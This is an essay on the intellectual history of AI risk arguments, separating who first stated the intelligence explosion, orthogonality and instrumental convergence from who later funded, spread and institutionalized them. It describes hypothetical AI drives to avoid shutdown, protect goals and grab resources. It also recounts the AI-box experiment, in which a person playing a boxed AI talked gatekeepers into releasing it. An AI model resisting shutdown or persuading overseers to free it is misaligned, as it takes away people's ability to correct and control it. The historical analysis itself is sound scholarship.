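# Where AI risk arguments were first made, and where they were funded, spread and institutionalized

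## What is being confused with what?

An AI risk argument starts from claims about intelligent machines and concludes that such machines could cause a catastrophe, perhaps one as severe as human extinction. Researchers wrote down the best-known examples before anyone had built a system to which they clearly applied. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, who examined 81 peer-reviewed papers on the subject, write that concern about these risks now shapes debate among technologists, NGOs, politicians and the media, although the underlying claim that AI could escape human control "remains highly contested".

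People who dispute AI risk arguments often attribute them to Silicon Valley, science fiction, or a handful of rich donors. Defenders reply that the worry is older than the companies and the donors. Both camps tend to treat "where did this come from?" as a single question, but it is at least six, and the answers can involve different people, cities and decades.

### Three arguments

A newcomer first needs to understand the arguments. One imaginary program, whose only goal is to calculate more decimals of pi, can illustrate all of them.

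**The intelligence explosion.** *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the statistician I. J. Good, who named the claim, argues that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task would also surpass them at designing machines, because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. It could then design a better machine, which could design a better one still, so capability could compound quickly and leave human intelligence far behind. If the pi program is a better programmer than its makers, it can rewrite its own code, and the rewritten version can find improvements the earlier one missed. How far this goes depends on whether each round of improvement makes the next easier or harder, and Good's premise about design does not settle that alone.

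The claim is often called "the Singularity", which adds to the confusion because the term has more than one meaning. According to *The Singularity Wars*, a short insider's guide to the organizations that used the word, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of what is now MIRI, favoured using it to mean the intelligence explosion, while the inventor Ray Kurzweil promoted using it to mean accelerating change. Accelerating change is a claim about the pace of technology in general, and a person can believe in it without believing that any machine will ever redesign itself.

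The **orthogonality thesis** is the claim that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. A machine would therefore not come to care about human welfare simply by becoming very clever. A program built to calculate pi could outthink every mathematician alive and still have no goal except more decimals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, gave the thesis its name and standard wording. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. This leaves open whether a fully *rational* being would also grasp moral truths and act on them. He allows some exceptions, such as a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long. He also says that the thesis concerns which combinations are possible, and that giving a machine a chosen goal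 may still be difficult in practice.

**Instrumental convergence.** Agents with very different final goals would tend to seek many of the same means, because some things are useful for nearly any purpose. These include staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming more capable and acquiring resources. A program whose goal is to calculate pi would produce no more decimals if somebody switched it off, so staying on serves its goal even though it has no fear of death. More computers would also let it calculate faster. Omohundro, a computer scientist whose papers Bostrom credits as pioneering, illustrated this with a chess-playing robot that resists being turned off (Omohundro 2008). *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro 2016) extends the point to companies, insect hives and bacteria, but makes an exception for "perverse" goals, such as the goal of turning oneself off.

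Bostrom combines the last two claims. If the pi program's final goal includes nothing about people, and it has reason to gather resources and remove threats, then people are in danger, because they are made of resources it could use and might pose a threat to it. He writes only that this holds "in many situations". Expansion may not be worth the resources it takes if an agent lacks efficient technology or faces rivals of similar strength. The intelligence explosion is a separate claim about how a machine might become powerful enough for any of this to matter. A person can accept the orthogonality thesis and think the explosion unlikely, or the other way round.

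All three have critics who respond to the reasoning itself. For instance, Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) objects to Omohundro's robot by arguing that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the space of moves its programmers gave it to search. Unplugging the computer is not a move in chess, so the program could never come up with a plan to prevent it, however much computing power it had. This looks right for an ordinary chess engine, but it is less clear whether it applies to a system that makes plans about the world outside the board, a case the paper also raises. Readers can take a side in this disagreement about goals and search spaces without knowing where Omohundro lived or who paid him.

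### Six questions about where an argument comes from

Suppose a mathematician in Kraków proves a theorem and publishes the proof in a small journal. For ten years a seminar of eight people works on it, cleaning up the lemmas and finding a few corollaries. One of the eight takes a job in Chicago, where a shipping heir who likes the subject pays for an institute and hires her to run it. A journalist then writes a bestseller about the theorem, and the state university creates a permanent chair in the field. Twenty years later, most people who know of the theorem first heard about it in Chicago, from someone the heir was paying.

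People can confuse where AI risk arguments were first made with where they were funded, spread and institutionalized. Suppose a theorem is proved in Kraków, an heir provides the money, and most students learn it in Chicago. "Chicago" correctly answers where most students learned the theorem, and "the heir" correctly answers who paid, but neither answers who proved it. Someone who doubts the third lemma has to read it, because where the theorem was proved or taught doesn't show whether the lemma is correct.

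The same questions apply to an argument about AI. Each stage in the table has its own question, and a different kind of record would answer each one.

| Stage | Question | Records that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Who first wrote the argument down, with its premises? | Dated texts |
| Incubation | Who discussed and developed it before outsiders took it up? | Mailing lists, forums, seminar papers, acknowledgements |
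| Relocation | Who moved where? | Addresses of people and organizations, year by year |
| Funding | Who paid? | Grant databases, tax filings, announcements of gifts |
| Amplification | Who gave it a larger or more influential audience? | Books, conferences, press coverage |
| Institutionalization | Who gave it lasting posts, budgets, organizations or legal effect? | Charters, payrolls, statutes |

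These stages can overlap or come in a different order. A gift that endows a permanent research centre is both funding and institutionalization, and people on a forum can keep developing an argument long after newspapers have covered it. Formulation is harder to date than the table makes it look, because ideas usually develop gradually. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas, lists Good's description of the intelligence explosion under 1959, six years before the paper in which he named it, and Alan Turing's prediction that machines would take control under 1951. Counting an argument as formulated only once someone has stated its premises as well as its conclusion helps to sort such cases, but still requires judgment.

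Readers most easily confuse the stages when a writer uses a place name as a label. About a decade ago, the Irish writer Mark O'Connell spent some months listening to people in San Francisco, London and Oxford talk about the dangers of AI. In *For 10 years I’ve listened to people say AI will kill us*, O'Connell (2026) calls them "the Cassandras of Silicon Valley" and names as their figurehead Bostrom, a Swede who ran an institute at Oxford. The label fairly describes a scene whose ideas were gaining ground in California, but a reader who took it as a guide to authorship would wrongly trace Bostrom's paper to North America.

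### The mistake in both directions

A cultural-origin critique criticizes AI risk arguments by appealing to the culture, ideology or place that the critic says they come from. *Culture in the Code* (2026), a recent example, treats Silicon Valley's stories about AI, including the story that AI "will either save or kill us all", as "culturally particular" and probably shaped most by English-language science fiction of the mid-twentieth century. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, which summarizes a paper by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, instead criticizes the ambition to build artificial general intelligence and looks for the ideology behind it.

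The genetic fallacy is the error of judging a claim true or false only by where it came from. The handbook chapter *Genetic Fallacy* (2018) says the fault lies in a conclusion that rests "solely on origin". The Fallacy Files' *Genetic Fallacy* gives the example of August Kekulé, who said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a dream about a snake biting its own tail. The dream is no evidence for or against the structure, so chemists had to test it. Klement's *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* argues that some inferences from the history of a belief are respectable, so a cultural-origin critique does not commit the fallacy merely by being about origins. But a critic who calls a story about AI risk parochial needs another premise to conclude that the machines are safe.

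Someone who confuses the stages may be wrong about where an argument originated. This mistake is different from the genetic fallacy and comes earlier, because the genetic fallacy is concluding too much from an argument's origin.

Critics usually make this mistake by reasoning backwards, from the people who promote or pay for an argument now to the people who must have thought of it. In the Chicago case, this is the student who sees the heir's name over the door and concludes that the theorem was made up to please the heir. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* comes close. It says the narrative of dangerous superintelligence has little to do with scientific consensus and is "emerging instead from particular corridors of power". Its evidence is that the narrative's loudest promoters, such as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, are building the systems they warn about. This is decent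 evidence about who amplifies the narrative, since Altman and Musk have very large audiences and an interest in how those audiences think about AI, but it isn't evidence about who first worked out the premises. The essay also traces the scenario back to Isaac Asimov and other science fiction, so perhaps "emerging" only means "gaining political force". If so, the sentence is a fair claim about power, though many readers will think it identifies who invented the idea.

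Criticism of the donors who fund AI risk work can be mistaken for a claim that they invented the arguments. In November 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, blamed American distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of wealthy philanthropists. He drew on the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who traces more than $1 billion to a small circle of donors and concludes that the movement is "a top down one". *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports both claims. Sacks's claim is about public opinion, and Weiss-Blatt's is about how a network of organizations came to exist. Neither claim implies that the donors invented the arguments. Sacks cites a poll in which 83 percent of Chinese respondents, but 39 percent of Americans, thought that AI's benefits outweigh its harms. The poll is weak evidence even for his claim about public opinion,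 because the two countries differ in many ways besides their philanthropists.

Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about the effective altruism movement, to which many of these donors belong, gave Roytburg two replies. The first was that most people's fears about AI concern cheating, bias and lost jobs rather than extinction. If he is right, that counts directly against Sacks, because most people's fears are not the one the donors' money promoted. The second was that wealthy people's agreement that a risk is serious "isn't an argument against it". He is right that their agreement doesn't discredit the arguments, but this doesn't show that the money had no effect on who got heard.

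Defenders make the mistake when they answer a question about money or influence by saying when the argument was first made. In the Chicago example, a colleague complains that the heir's institute never hires anyone who works on a rival subject, and the director replies that the theorem was proved in Kraków before the heir was born. She is right about the history, but her reply doesn't address the complaint. The equivalent in the AI debate would be answering a critic who asks who is paying for the conference by saying that a statistician wrote the argument down in 1965.

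Most real defenders are more careful than that, and the closest example is a reply about motives. Some commentators suspect that AI companies talk about extinction to hype their products, distract from present harms, or win rules that shut out smaller competitors. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, a 2026 blog post, replies that the companies' leaders were worried before they had companies. Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, took part in a written debate about the risk in October 2013, when he did not work in the technology industry. Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence in February 2015, ten months before he started OpenAI.

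Here the older date is relevant to the charge, because Amodei could hardly have been advertising in 2013 the products of a firm he co-founded in 2021. Altman's ten months are weaker evidence, since he may well have had his venture in mind that long before launching it. But these dates show when two executives took up a worry that others had already put into writing, so they are more relevant to the history of the executives than to that of the arguments. They are also evidence about motive, not power. Amodei may have been entirely sincere since 2013, and Anthropic may still have far more say than its critics over which dangers a government hears about and which rules it considers.

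## Where were the main arguments first stated?

The first statement of an argument can mean the first mention of the idea, which may be half a sentence with no defense, the first version with premises a reader can check, or the first use of the named thesis that later writers cite. These can be decades apart, and whoever supplies the name tends to get credit for all three. An argument might therefore have begun in Silicon Valley in one of these senses but not in the others.

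"Where" is also ambiguous, because an author may live in one place, speak in another and publish in a third. For each early text, it helps to know who employed the author, who first heard the argument, and who paid for the occasion.

### The intelligence explosion

Alan Turing warned about intelligent machines at least twice in 1951, when he was at the University of Manchester. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes a passage in which Turing supposes that a machine might think better than people do. Even if people kept such machines in check by "turning off the power at strategic moments", Turing wrote, the species ought to feel "greatly humbled". His other warning, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), was a talk for *The '51 Society*, a discussion programme that the BBC made in its Manchester studio. In it, he said to expect machines to take control at some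 stage. He did not describe a machine that designs its own successor, which is a necessary step in an intelligence explosion.

I. J. Good, who had been Turing's main statistician at the wartime codebreaking centre at Bletchley Park, made the argument about machines designing better machines in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959). The text comes from a lecture he gave on 17 December 1958 at an IBM laboratory in Yorktown Heights, New York. One of the laboratory's departments sponsored the lecture, and IBM printed the text the following June. Most of it concerns the perceptron, an early artificial neural network, and whether engineers should copy the brain. On the last page before the references, Good writes that once somebody has designed a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, people can set it to work designing a better one. At that point "an 'explosion'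 will clearly occur". He writes that the result could be a Utopia or "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handle the problem, so the important thing is to give them the aim of serving human beings.

Good also gave a reason to expect the change to be sudden. He thought a mechanical brain would probably be of little use until it was close to some critical size. If so, the world would pass quickly from having no very good machines to having a great many exceedingly good ones. He concluded that simulating intelligence on ordinary computers was especially important work, because it would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. This is recognizably an AI risk argument, and Good made it more than a decade before journalists began using the name "Silicon Valley".

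He worked mostly for the British government at the time. According to the curriculum vitae published by Virginia Tech (2004), where he later taught, he was at the signals intelligence agency GCHQ until 1959. He spent a few weeks of 1958 and 1959 as a consultant to IBM, partly to evaluate the perceptron, and then joined the Admiralty Research Laboratory. The title page of the printed lecture lists his affiliation as the Royal Naval Scientific Service, presumably because he had changed jobs before IBM printed it.

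Good returned to the subject three years later in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), published in an anthology he edited. The paper describes a route to a machine good enough to design a better one. Engineers would first build something with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. They could then probably build the equivalent of a human baby for many times the money, and the equivalent of the baby Newton for a little more. They would educate it, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine. Good used "explosive" to mean progress far faster than any science had ever seen. He considered the objection that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, and thought it "odds on" that it had none. His endnote on the explosion cites the IBM lecture and a 1951 page of the *Journal of the Royal Statistical Society*, which would mean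 that some form of the idea appeared in a British journal in the year of Turing's broadcasts.

**Los Angeles.** Good's 1965 chapter is usually cited instead of either of these texts, and it grew partly out of a talk in Los Angeles. flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964* reproduces Good's footnote about the chapter's origins. He based it on talks he gave at a conference at the University of California, Los Angeles, in October 1962 and at a meeting of the IEEE, the electrical engineers' institute, in January 1963. He finished a draft in April 1963 and amended it slightly in May 1964. The argument had already been in print for at least three years when he spoke in Los Angeles.

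In 1959 Good simply asserted that a good enough machine could design a better one. His 1965 chapter added the premise that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, which makes the conclusion follow. Anyone who thinks the argument wasn't fully stated until that premise was written down will prefer the 1965 date, though Good may have first said the premise aloud in Los Angeles.

Even then, Good was speaking to a university conference on "biocommunications" at a neuropsychiatric institute, more than 300 miles from Palo Alto. From 1962 to 1964 he worked for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US military research organization, and he thanks one of its staff, Euthie Anthony, for typing the manuscript. He also calls it "curious" how seldom anyone outside science fiction makes the point, which he would probably not have written if he had picked up the idea from colleagues in California.

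Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer at San Diego State University, gave the intelligence explosion its most popular label, "the Singularity". He presented his essay in 1993 at a symposium sponsored by NASA and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) quotes Good at length and grants that he "captured the essence of the runaway", but complains that Good does not pursue its most disturbing consequences. The complaint is fair to the 1965 passage but less fair to Good himself, who had mentioned human extermination in 1959.

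Almost no evidence suggests that the main arguments were first stated in Silicon Valley. The closest links are to southern California, where one of the two talks behind the best-known version took place and where a professor in San Diego later helped make the idea famous. Bay Area researchers have not claimed otherwise. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), writing at MIRI in Berkeley, open their chapter on the intelligence explosion by citing Turing's papers of 1950 and 1951 and Good's lecture of 1959.

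### The orthogonality thesis

Good wrote in 1959 that people must give machines the aim of serving human beings. He assumed, without defending it, that clever machines would not arrive at that aim by themselves. This is the idea behind the orthogonality thesis.

Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, came closer a year later. He lectured in Chicago on 27 December 1959, at the annual meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, and the association's journal *Science* published a version the following May. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) disputes the belief that nothing can come out of a machine except what people have put into it, citing a draughts program that could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of training. He also argues that machines act faster than people can follow, so by the time anybody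 understands what a machine is doing, it may be too late to turn it off.

Two of Wiener's examples show that a machine can be good at reaching a target that isn't sensible. In the first, he expected armies to train machines to direct a push-button war. The machines would have to learn from war games, because enough real wars to train them would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival. The second example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. The owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

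Wiener's article is about particular machines with badly chosen instructions, while the orthogonality thesis is a general claim about which goals and levels of intelligence can be combined, so it would be a stretch to call him its author. Elsewhere in the article he seems to reject one of the combinations the thesis allows. He writes that people want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but that complete subservience and complete intelligence "do not go together". Under the thesis they could, since a brilliant machine might have obedience as its final goal.

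The idea next appeared in Georgia, where the Singularity Institute was based in the Atlanta area until February 2005, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Eliezer Yudkowsky published *Creating Friendly AI* there, as a draft on 18 April 2001 and in a first full version on 15 June. The timeline also dates his realization that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality to between 2000 and 2003, so he wrote the work while he was changing his mind. *Creating Friendly AI* is a long treatise on how to design a friendly machine, which presupposes that an intelligent machine might otherwise be unfriendly. But it treats this as a working assumption for an engineering project rather than a thesis about minds in general.

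Nick Bostrom wrote down the orthogonality thesis at Oxford, in a 2003 essay on the ethics of advanced AI. He said that a superintelligence could have an arbitrary sole goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, because artificial minds need not share human motives. The passage is short, but it gives a reason for its conclusion and applies to any goal, not only paperclips. *The Superintelligent Will* added the name, the careful wording and the list of exceptions in 2012.

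Between the two papers, the question came up at Stanford. According to the *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links*, Bostrom spoke on AI and existential risks at the first Singularity Summit in 2006. At the same event, the philosopher Max More asked in the title of his talk whether superintelligence would come with "superwisdom", which is the question the orthogonality thesis answers. An attendee could therefore truthfully remember meeting the issue in Silicon Valley six years before it had its present name. Stanford helped to spread the question, but the orthogonality argument wasn't first stated in Silicon Valley either.

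### Instrumental convergence

Silicon Valley has a stronger claim to this argument than to the others, but parts of it are older and come from elsewhere. Good noticed in 1962 that a selfish machine "might not wish to replace itself" by designing a much better one. His solution was to let the machine improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. This partly anticipates the idea of self-preservation as an obstacle, but Good treats it as a consequence of selfishness. The later argument is more worrying because it doesn't depend on the machine being selfish.

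By 2003 two other pieces were in print, one about acquiring resources and the other about protecting a goal. In *Creating Friendly AI*, a machine asked to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, turns the solar system into computers to get more computing power, and humanity dies along the way. Bostrom's paperclip maker would resist any attempt to change its goal. Neither author had yet combined these examples into a general claim about what nearly all agents would do.

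Stephen Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* aimed to show that even AI systems with harmless goals could behave harmfully. The paper gives his affiliation as Self-Aware Systems, his company in Palo Alto. The company complained that existing software manipulates bits without understanding what they mean, and said it was developing a new kind that would understand them. Omohundro therefore came to the subject as someone who hoped to build such systems.

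Omohundro defines a drive as a tendency that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts it. He argues that a system that seeks goals will tend to model its own operation and improve itself. To improve itself, it needs to be clear about what counts as an improvement, so it will tend to express its goals as a utility function, a rule that scores every possible outcome. If somebody altered the rule, the system would stop working for the outcomes it now scores highly, so it has a reason to protect the rule. The same reasoning yields the drives to stay switched on and to gather resources. Omohundro's argument improves on Good's selfish machine because it doesn't rely on greed or fear.

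People sometimes say that Omohundro worked out the basic AI drives in Palo Alto and presented them at the Singularity Summit before he published them. The dates are consistent with this. His talk at the Summit, held in the San Francisco Bay Area on 8 and 9 September 2007, was titled "The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence". According to the archive page for Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), he posted the paper on his company's website on 30 November, and he revised it in January. The proceedings came out in February 2008, and he presented the paper in Memphis, Tennessee, on 3 March, according to his *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009).

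The title of the September talk does not mention drives, but a title is weak evidence of what a speaker said. The reading list in the EA Forum's reference entry *Basic AI drive* includes a 2007 paper by Omohundro, issued by his company, with exactly the same title as the talk, and places it before his better-known paper. Omohundro derives the drives from self-improvement, so a talk and a paper on the nature of self-improving systems very probably contained at least some of them. The claim about the Summit is therefore likely to be right, though it remains an inference.

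If this account is right, Omohundro first presented his argument at a Singularity Summit, before he had published it. The Singularity Institute ran the Summits to bring its subject to a wider public, so that weekend would belong to the history of both the argument and its publicity. Of the three cases, this is the only one in which a critic who treats formulation and amplification as a single event would not be far wrong.

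There is a fair amount of truth in the claim that instrumental convergence came from Silicon Valley. Omohundro made the general argument from a Palo Alto company address, probably to a Bay Area audience first. But earlier examples came from Atlanta and Oxford, the first academic conference where the argument was presented was in Tennessee, and Bostrom named it "instrumental convergence" at Oxford in 2012. The company's address also doesn't show that the argument came from the technology industry or expressed its outlook, since that depends on how Omohundro reached his conclusions.

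### The earliest statements side by side

In the table, "payer" means whoever bore the cost of the author's time or of the occasion. For academics this is normally the employer.

| What was first | Author and date | Place | Employer | Venue | Payer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea that machines may take control | Turing, 1951 | Manchester | University of Manchester | BBC radio talk | BBC (the programme) |
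| Explosion: argument in outline | Good, lecture 1958, print 1959 | Yorktown Heights, New York | British government; IBM as consultant | IBM research lecture | IBM |
| Explosion: full premises and name | Good, talks 1962–63, print 1965 | Los Angeles; an IEEE meeting | Institute for Defense Analyses | Conference talks, then a book chapter | Institute for Defense Analyses (salary and typing) |
| Orthogonality: idea, by example | Wiener, lecture 1959, print 1960 | Chicago | MIT | Scientific meeting, then *Science* | MIT (salary) |
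| Orthogonality: argument | Bostrom, 2003 | Oxford | University of Oxford | Academic collection | Academic post |
| Instrumental convergence: idea, by example | Yudkowsky, 2001 | Atlanta area | Singularity Institute | The institute's own publication | Singularity Institute |
| Instrumental convergence: argument | Omohundro, 2007 online, 2008 print | Palo Alto; presented in Memphis | Self-Aware Systems | Company website, then conference proceedings | His own company |
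| Orthogonality and instrumental convergence: names | Bostrom, 2012 | Oxford | University of Oxford | Philosophy journal | Academic post |

Some of these rows depend on judgment. If Wiener's war game counts as an argument, orthogonality was first stated in Chicago rather than Oxford. If the solar system full of computers counts as a statement of the general point, instrumental convergence was first stated in Atlanta rather than Palo Alto. However these cases are reasonably settled, at least one of the three arguments was first stated outside California.

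### How Californian was the Extropians list?

People may have discussed the ideas in the table for years before they were published. In the 1990s, many of the people who talked about superintelligence did so on the Extropians mailing list. The list belonged to the Extropy Institute, a California nonprofit for people who hoped that technology would remove the limits on human life and intelligence. Its co-founder, Max More, was an Englishman who had moved to the state.

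The institute was in California, but its email list had subscribers elsewhere. Bostrom wrote to the list as a student in London. Anders Sandberg, later his colleague at Oxford, wrote from Stockholm, and Yudkowsky wrote from Chicago. Many Californians took part too, but members could develop an argument on the list without moving to California or absorbing much of its culture.

Good published the idea of an intelligence explosion some thirty years before the list existed, so it did not originate there. The origin of orthogonality and instrumental convergence is less clear, because two of the people who later wrote important versions of them were regular participants. They very likely learned something from one another, so the list may well have helped these ideas develop.

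On 1 January 2000 Yudkowsky sent "The Plan to Singularity" to the Extropians and two other mailing lists, on one of which the document had been mentioned the previous September. The Extropians were thus one of several audiences for something he had already written, which shows how hard it is to infer from a posting on their list that an argument originated with them. The document was also a plan for creating superhuman AI, and he wrote it before or while he was coming to doubt that such a machine would share human morality. Five weeks later the first message went out on another list, SL4, whose subjects included superintelligent AI and existential risks, so by then the discussion did not depend on the Extropians.

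A historian would need a message that sets out the premises and predates *Creating Friendly AI* or Bostrom's essay to credit the list with formulating either argument. Such a message may well exist. It would change the date in the table, and perhaps the author, but the place would depend on where its writer was living.

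## How did the arguments come to be based in the Bay Area?

When the SL4 mailing list opened in February 2000, Yudkowsky wanted someone to build a superintelligent machine as soon as possible. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) suggested a target date of 2010 and said 2005 would be better. He called the plan an "interventionist timeline", meaning a description of how to change the future rather than a forecast.

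That July he founded the Singularity Institute in Georgia with Sabine Atkins and Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur he had met through the Extropians list. The institute's tax filings, which Timelines quotes, gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". "Friendly" was a technical term for an AI that benefits people and does not harm them, however intelligent it becomes. Yudkowsky announced the Singularity Institute's charitable status in April 2001 in *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, a notice on the website of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology group. He wrote that the long-term purpose was "to directly implement" the Singularity, which meant the institute intended to build the AI itself. He added that it was beginning to "evangelize" Friendly AI to other projects.

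The best-known product of these years is probably the AI-box experiment. Many people, when they first hear about dangerous machines, suggest sealing the machine off and having a person guard the only exit. Yudkowsky tested this by playing the machine and exchanging messages with a volunteer gatekeeper. He talked Nathan Russell into releasing him in March 2002, and David McFadzean in July. One persuader and two volunteers make a tiny sample, and he did not publish the conversations, so nobody else can judge what persuaded the volunteers. Still, the experiment is an example of incubation, in which a few people work on a common objection, and they could do that by email from anywhere.

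### Did the worry arrive with the move?

Encyclopedia articles about MIRI commonly say that Yudkowsky founded the institute to speed up AI, that he came to fear the results, and that in 2005 the institute moved to Silicon Valley and began to focus on risk. If that were right, the institute would have turned to risk at the same time as it moved, and a critic could reasonably suspect that its concern came from Silicon Valley.

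But Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, had described the danger in strong terms nearly four years before the move. He wrote that failure would have "arbitrarily large" negative consequences and that the stakes were "simply, the future of humanity". He told designers to assume that they could not forcibly constrain an AI. He also ruled out any safety measure that relied on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because such measures would fail in the long term. The table of contents marks the policy sections on regulation and relinquishment (giving up a technology) with a minus sign and "selective support" with a plus. He wanted to deal with the danger by backing the right projects rather than by having governments stop the wrong ones.

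MIRI's later typeset copy gives San Francisco as the place of publication, but the institute was still in Georgia in June 2001. Anyone who relied on that line would date the arguments' arrival in California about four years too early.

The institute also did not begin as a risk organization. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, Yudkowsky recalls that until 2000 he had wanted "any superintelligence, as fast as possible". He thought that if life had a meaning, a superintelligent machine would discover it and act on it. Friendly AI began as his backup plan in case life had no meaning, which he thought unlikely. With a backup, being wrong no longer seemed disastrous, so he could admit to a 10 percent chance of error, and later to 20 percent. He gave up a 1999 plan for a huge open-source AI project, but his strategy otherwise hardly changed, and he still expected the institute to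 start coding as soon as it had the money.

Yudkowsky's thinking changed in late 2002. In his 2008 essay *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he describes looking back at the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 and realizing what they would have done if anyone had built them. He concluded that he had to stop and admit he was not ready to write code.

Yudkowsky published these recollections to teach readers how to admit mistakes, and a dramatic turning point helps such a lesson. The dated records suggest a more gradual change. His story fits the institute's decision in 2003 to cancel Flare, a programming language it had been developing to help create its AI. But in April of that year he told SL4 that the institute needed "extremely bright programmers", and that he hoped to write a book on rationality to attract them. He apparently still planned to build the AI, but later.

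By 2004, before the move, the institute was presenting its concerns to the public. Its May newsletter, *The SIAI Voice* (2004), carried the description "A nonprofit and community for humane AI research". According to the encyclopedia entry *Singularity Institute* (2011), the institute launched AsimovLaws.com, a website about the morality of AI, that summer, two days before the film *I, Robot* was released.

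The institute's filings show no change in its stated purpose until 2007. If it had turned to AI risk when it moved to California, it might also have changed that purpose in 2005.

| Years | Purpose stated in the tax filings |
|---|---|
| 2000–2006 | "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" |
| 2007–2009 | Develop "safe, stable and self-modifying" general AI; support research and foster a research community |
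| 2010–2012 | Develop the theory and particulars of safe self-improving AI; support research; improve humanity's odds of surviving future technology |
| 2013–2015 | Ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact, through research, public awareness and advice; build such an intelligence "as necessary" |

Charities often copy this line from one year's form to the next, so it is poor evidence of what anyone thought in a given month. But the table doesn't fit the encyclopedia account of either the early or the later years. The line included safety from the beginning, in the word "Friendly", and still included the ambition to build the machine eight years after the move. Human survival first appears in the line in 2010.

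The audience did change in 2005. That year Yudkowsky drafted chapters for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book edited by Bostrom and Milan Ćirković that appeared in 2008. He had written the nearly 300 pages of *Creating Friendly AI* for people who might build such a machine. The chapters were for readers interested in catastrophes of every kind, most of whom would never build one. One chapter, "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", treats AI as one danger among others and also as a possible remedy. The institute also gave talks on AI and existential risk in 2005, including one at Stanford. The encyclopedia account is therefore right that the institute did more to publicize the risk after it moved, though it is mistaken about when the institute began to believe in the risk.

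The institute's website may have contributed to the mistake, since a visitor who read only the site in 2006 could easily have thought the institute still wanted to hasten the Singularity. In April of that year, a commenter on *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*, a post on the life-extension blog Fight Aging!, quoted the site's statement that the institute existed "to accelerate the arrival of the Singularity". Someone replying for the institute said that some of the content was four or five years out of date, and that "at this time we are not confident" the outcome would be good. The commenter asked why people who expected a probable disaster would work to bring it closer. The institute's representative answered that somebody would eventually build a self-improving machine anyway, so it was better to find out first whether a Friendly one was possible.

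The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) later exaggerated in the other direction, claiming that the institute had argued since its founding in 2000 that self-improving AI was an existential risk. That is fair from 2001 onward, but Yudkowsky has said that in 2000 he thought of the danger as an unlikely case that needed a backup plan.

### Moving closer to the donors

The institute moved to the Bay Area on 2 February 2005. In a notice preserved in LessWrong's *The SF Bay Area*, it said the move should help it "stay in better contact with donors, and cultivate team members and additional collaborators". According to the notice, executive director Tyler Emerson, advocacy director Michael Anissimov and Yudkowsky were now in the area.

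The institute's notice listed donors first among its reasons for moving, which is good evidence for critics who connect AI risk arguments with Silicon Valley money. But the institute had already been publishing on Friendly AI for almost four years, so the notice doesn't show that the arguments began with that money.

The move soon helped the institute. The investor Peter Thiel matched donations to it that winter and joined its board of advisors in February 2006. Fight Aging! credited Emerson with turning a "force-of-will personal venture" into a professional advocacy group. Emerson wrote in to say that Thiel had become involved partly because Yudkowsky's work impressed him. Emerson obviously wanted donors to believe this, but both explanations can be true. Yudkowsky supplied the ideas, and Emerson and the new location made it easier for a wealthy donor to come across them.

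### Two blogs and a house in Santa Clara

The arguments kept developing after the institute moved, and much of the discussion still took place outside California. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University in Virginia, started the blog *Overcoming Bias* in November 2006 with sponsorship from Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Yudkowsky became one of its main writers. Most of his posts there are part of what readers call the Sequences, a long series on how to reason well that he finished in April 2009. The series was close to the book he had described to SL4 from Georgia six years earlier.

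Hanson, in Virginia, and Yudkowsky, in California, debated the intelligence explosion on the Oxford-sponsored blog in November and December 2008. Yudkowsky thought that a single project's AI might improve itself so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world. Hanson expected progress to come from many separate innovations, which would spread between competitors before any one of them could get that far ahead. Their debate was one of the main tests of the argument, and it addressed the question about successive rounds of improvement that Good had left open.

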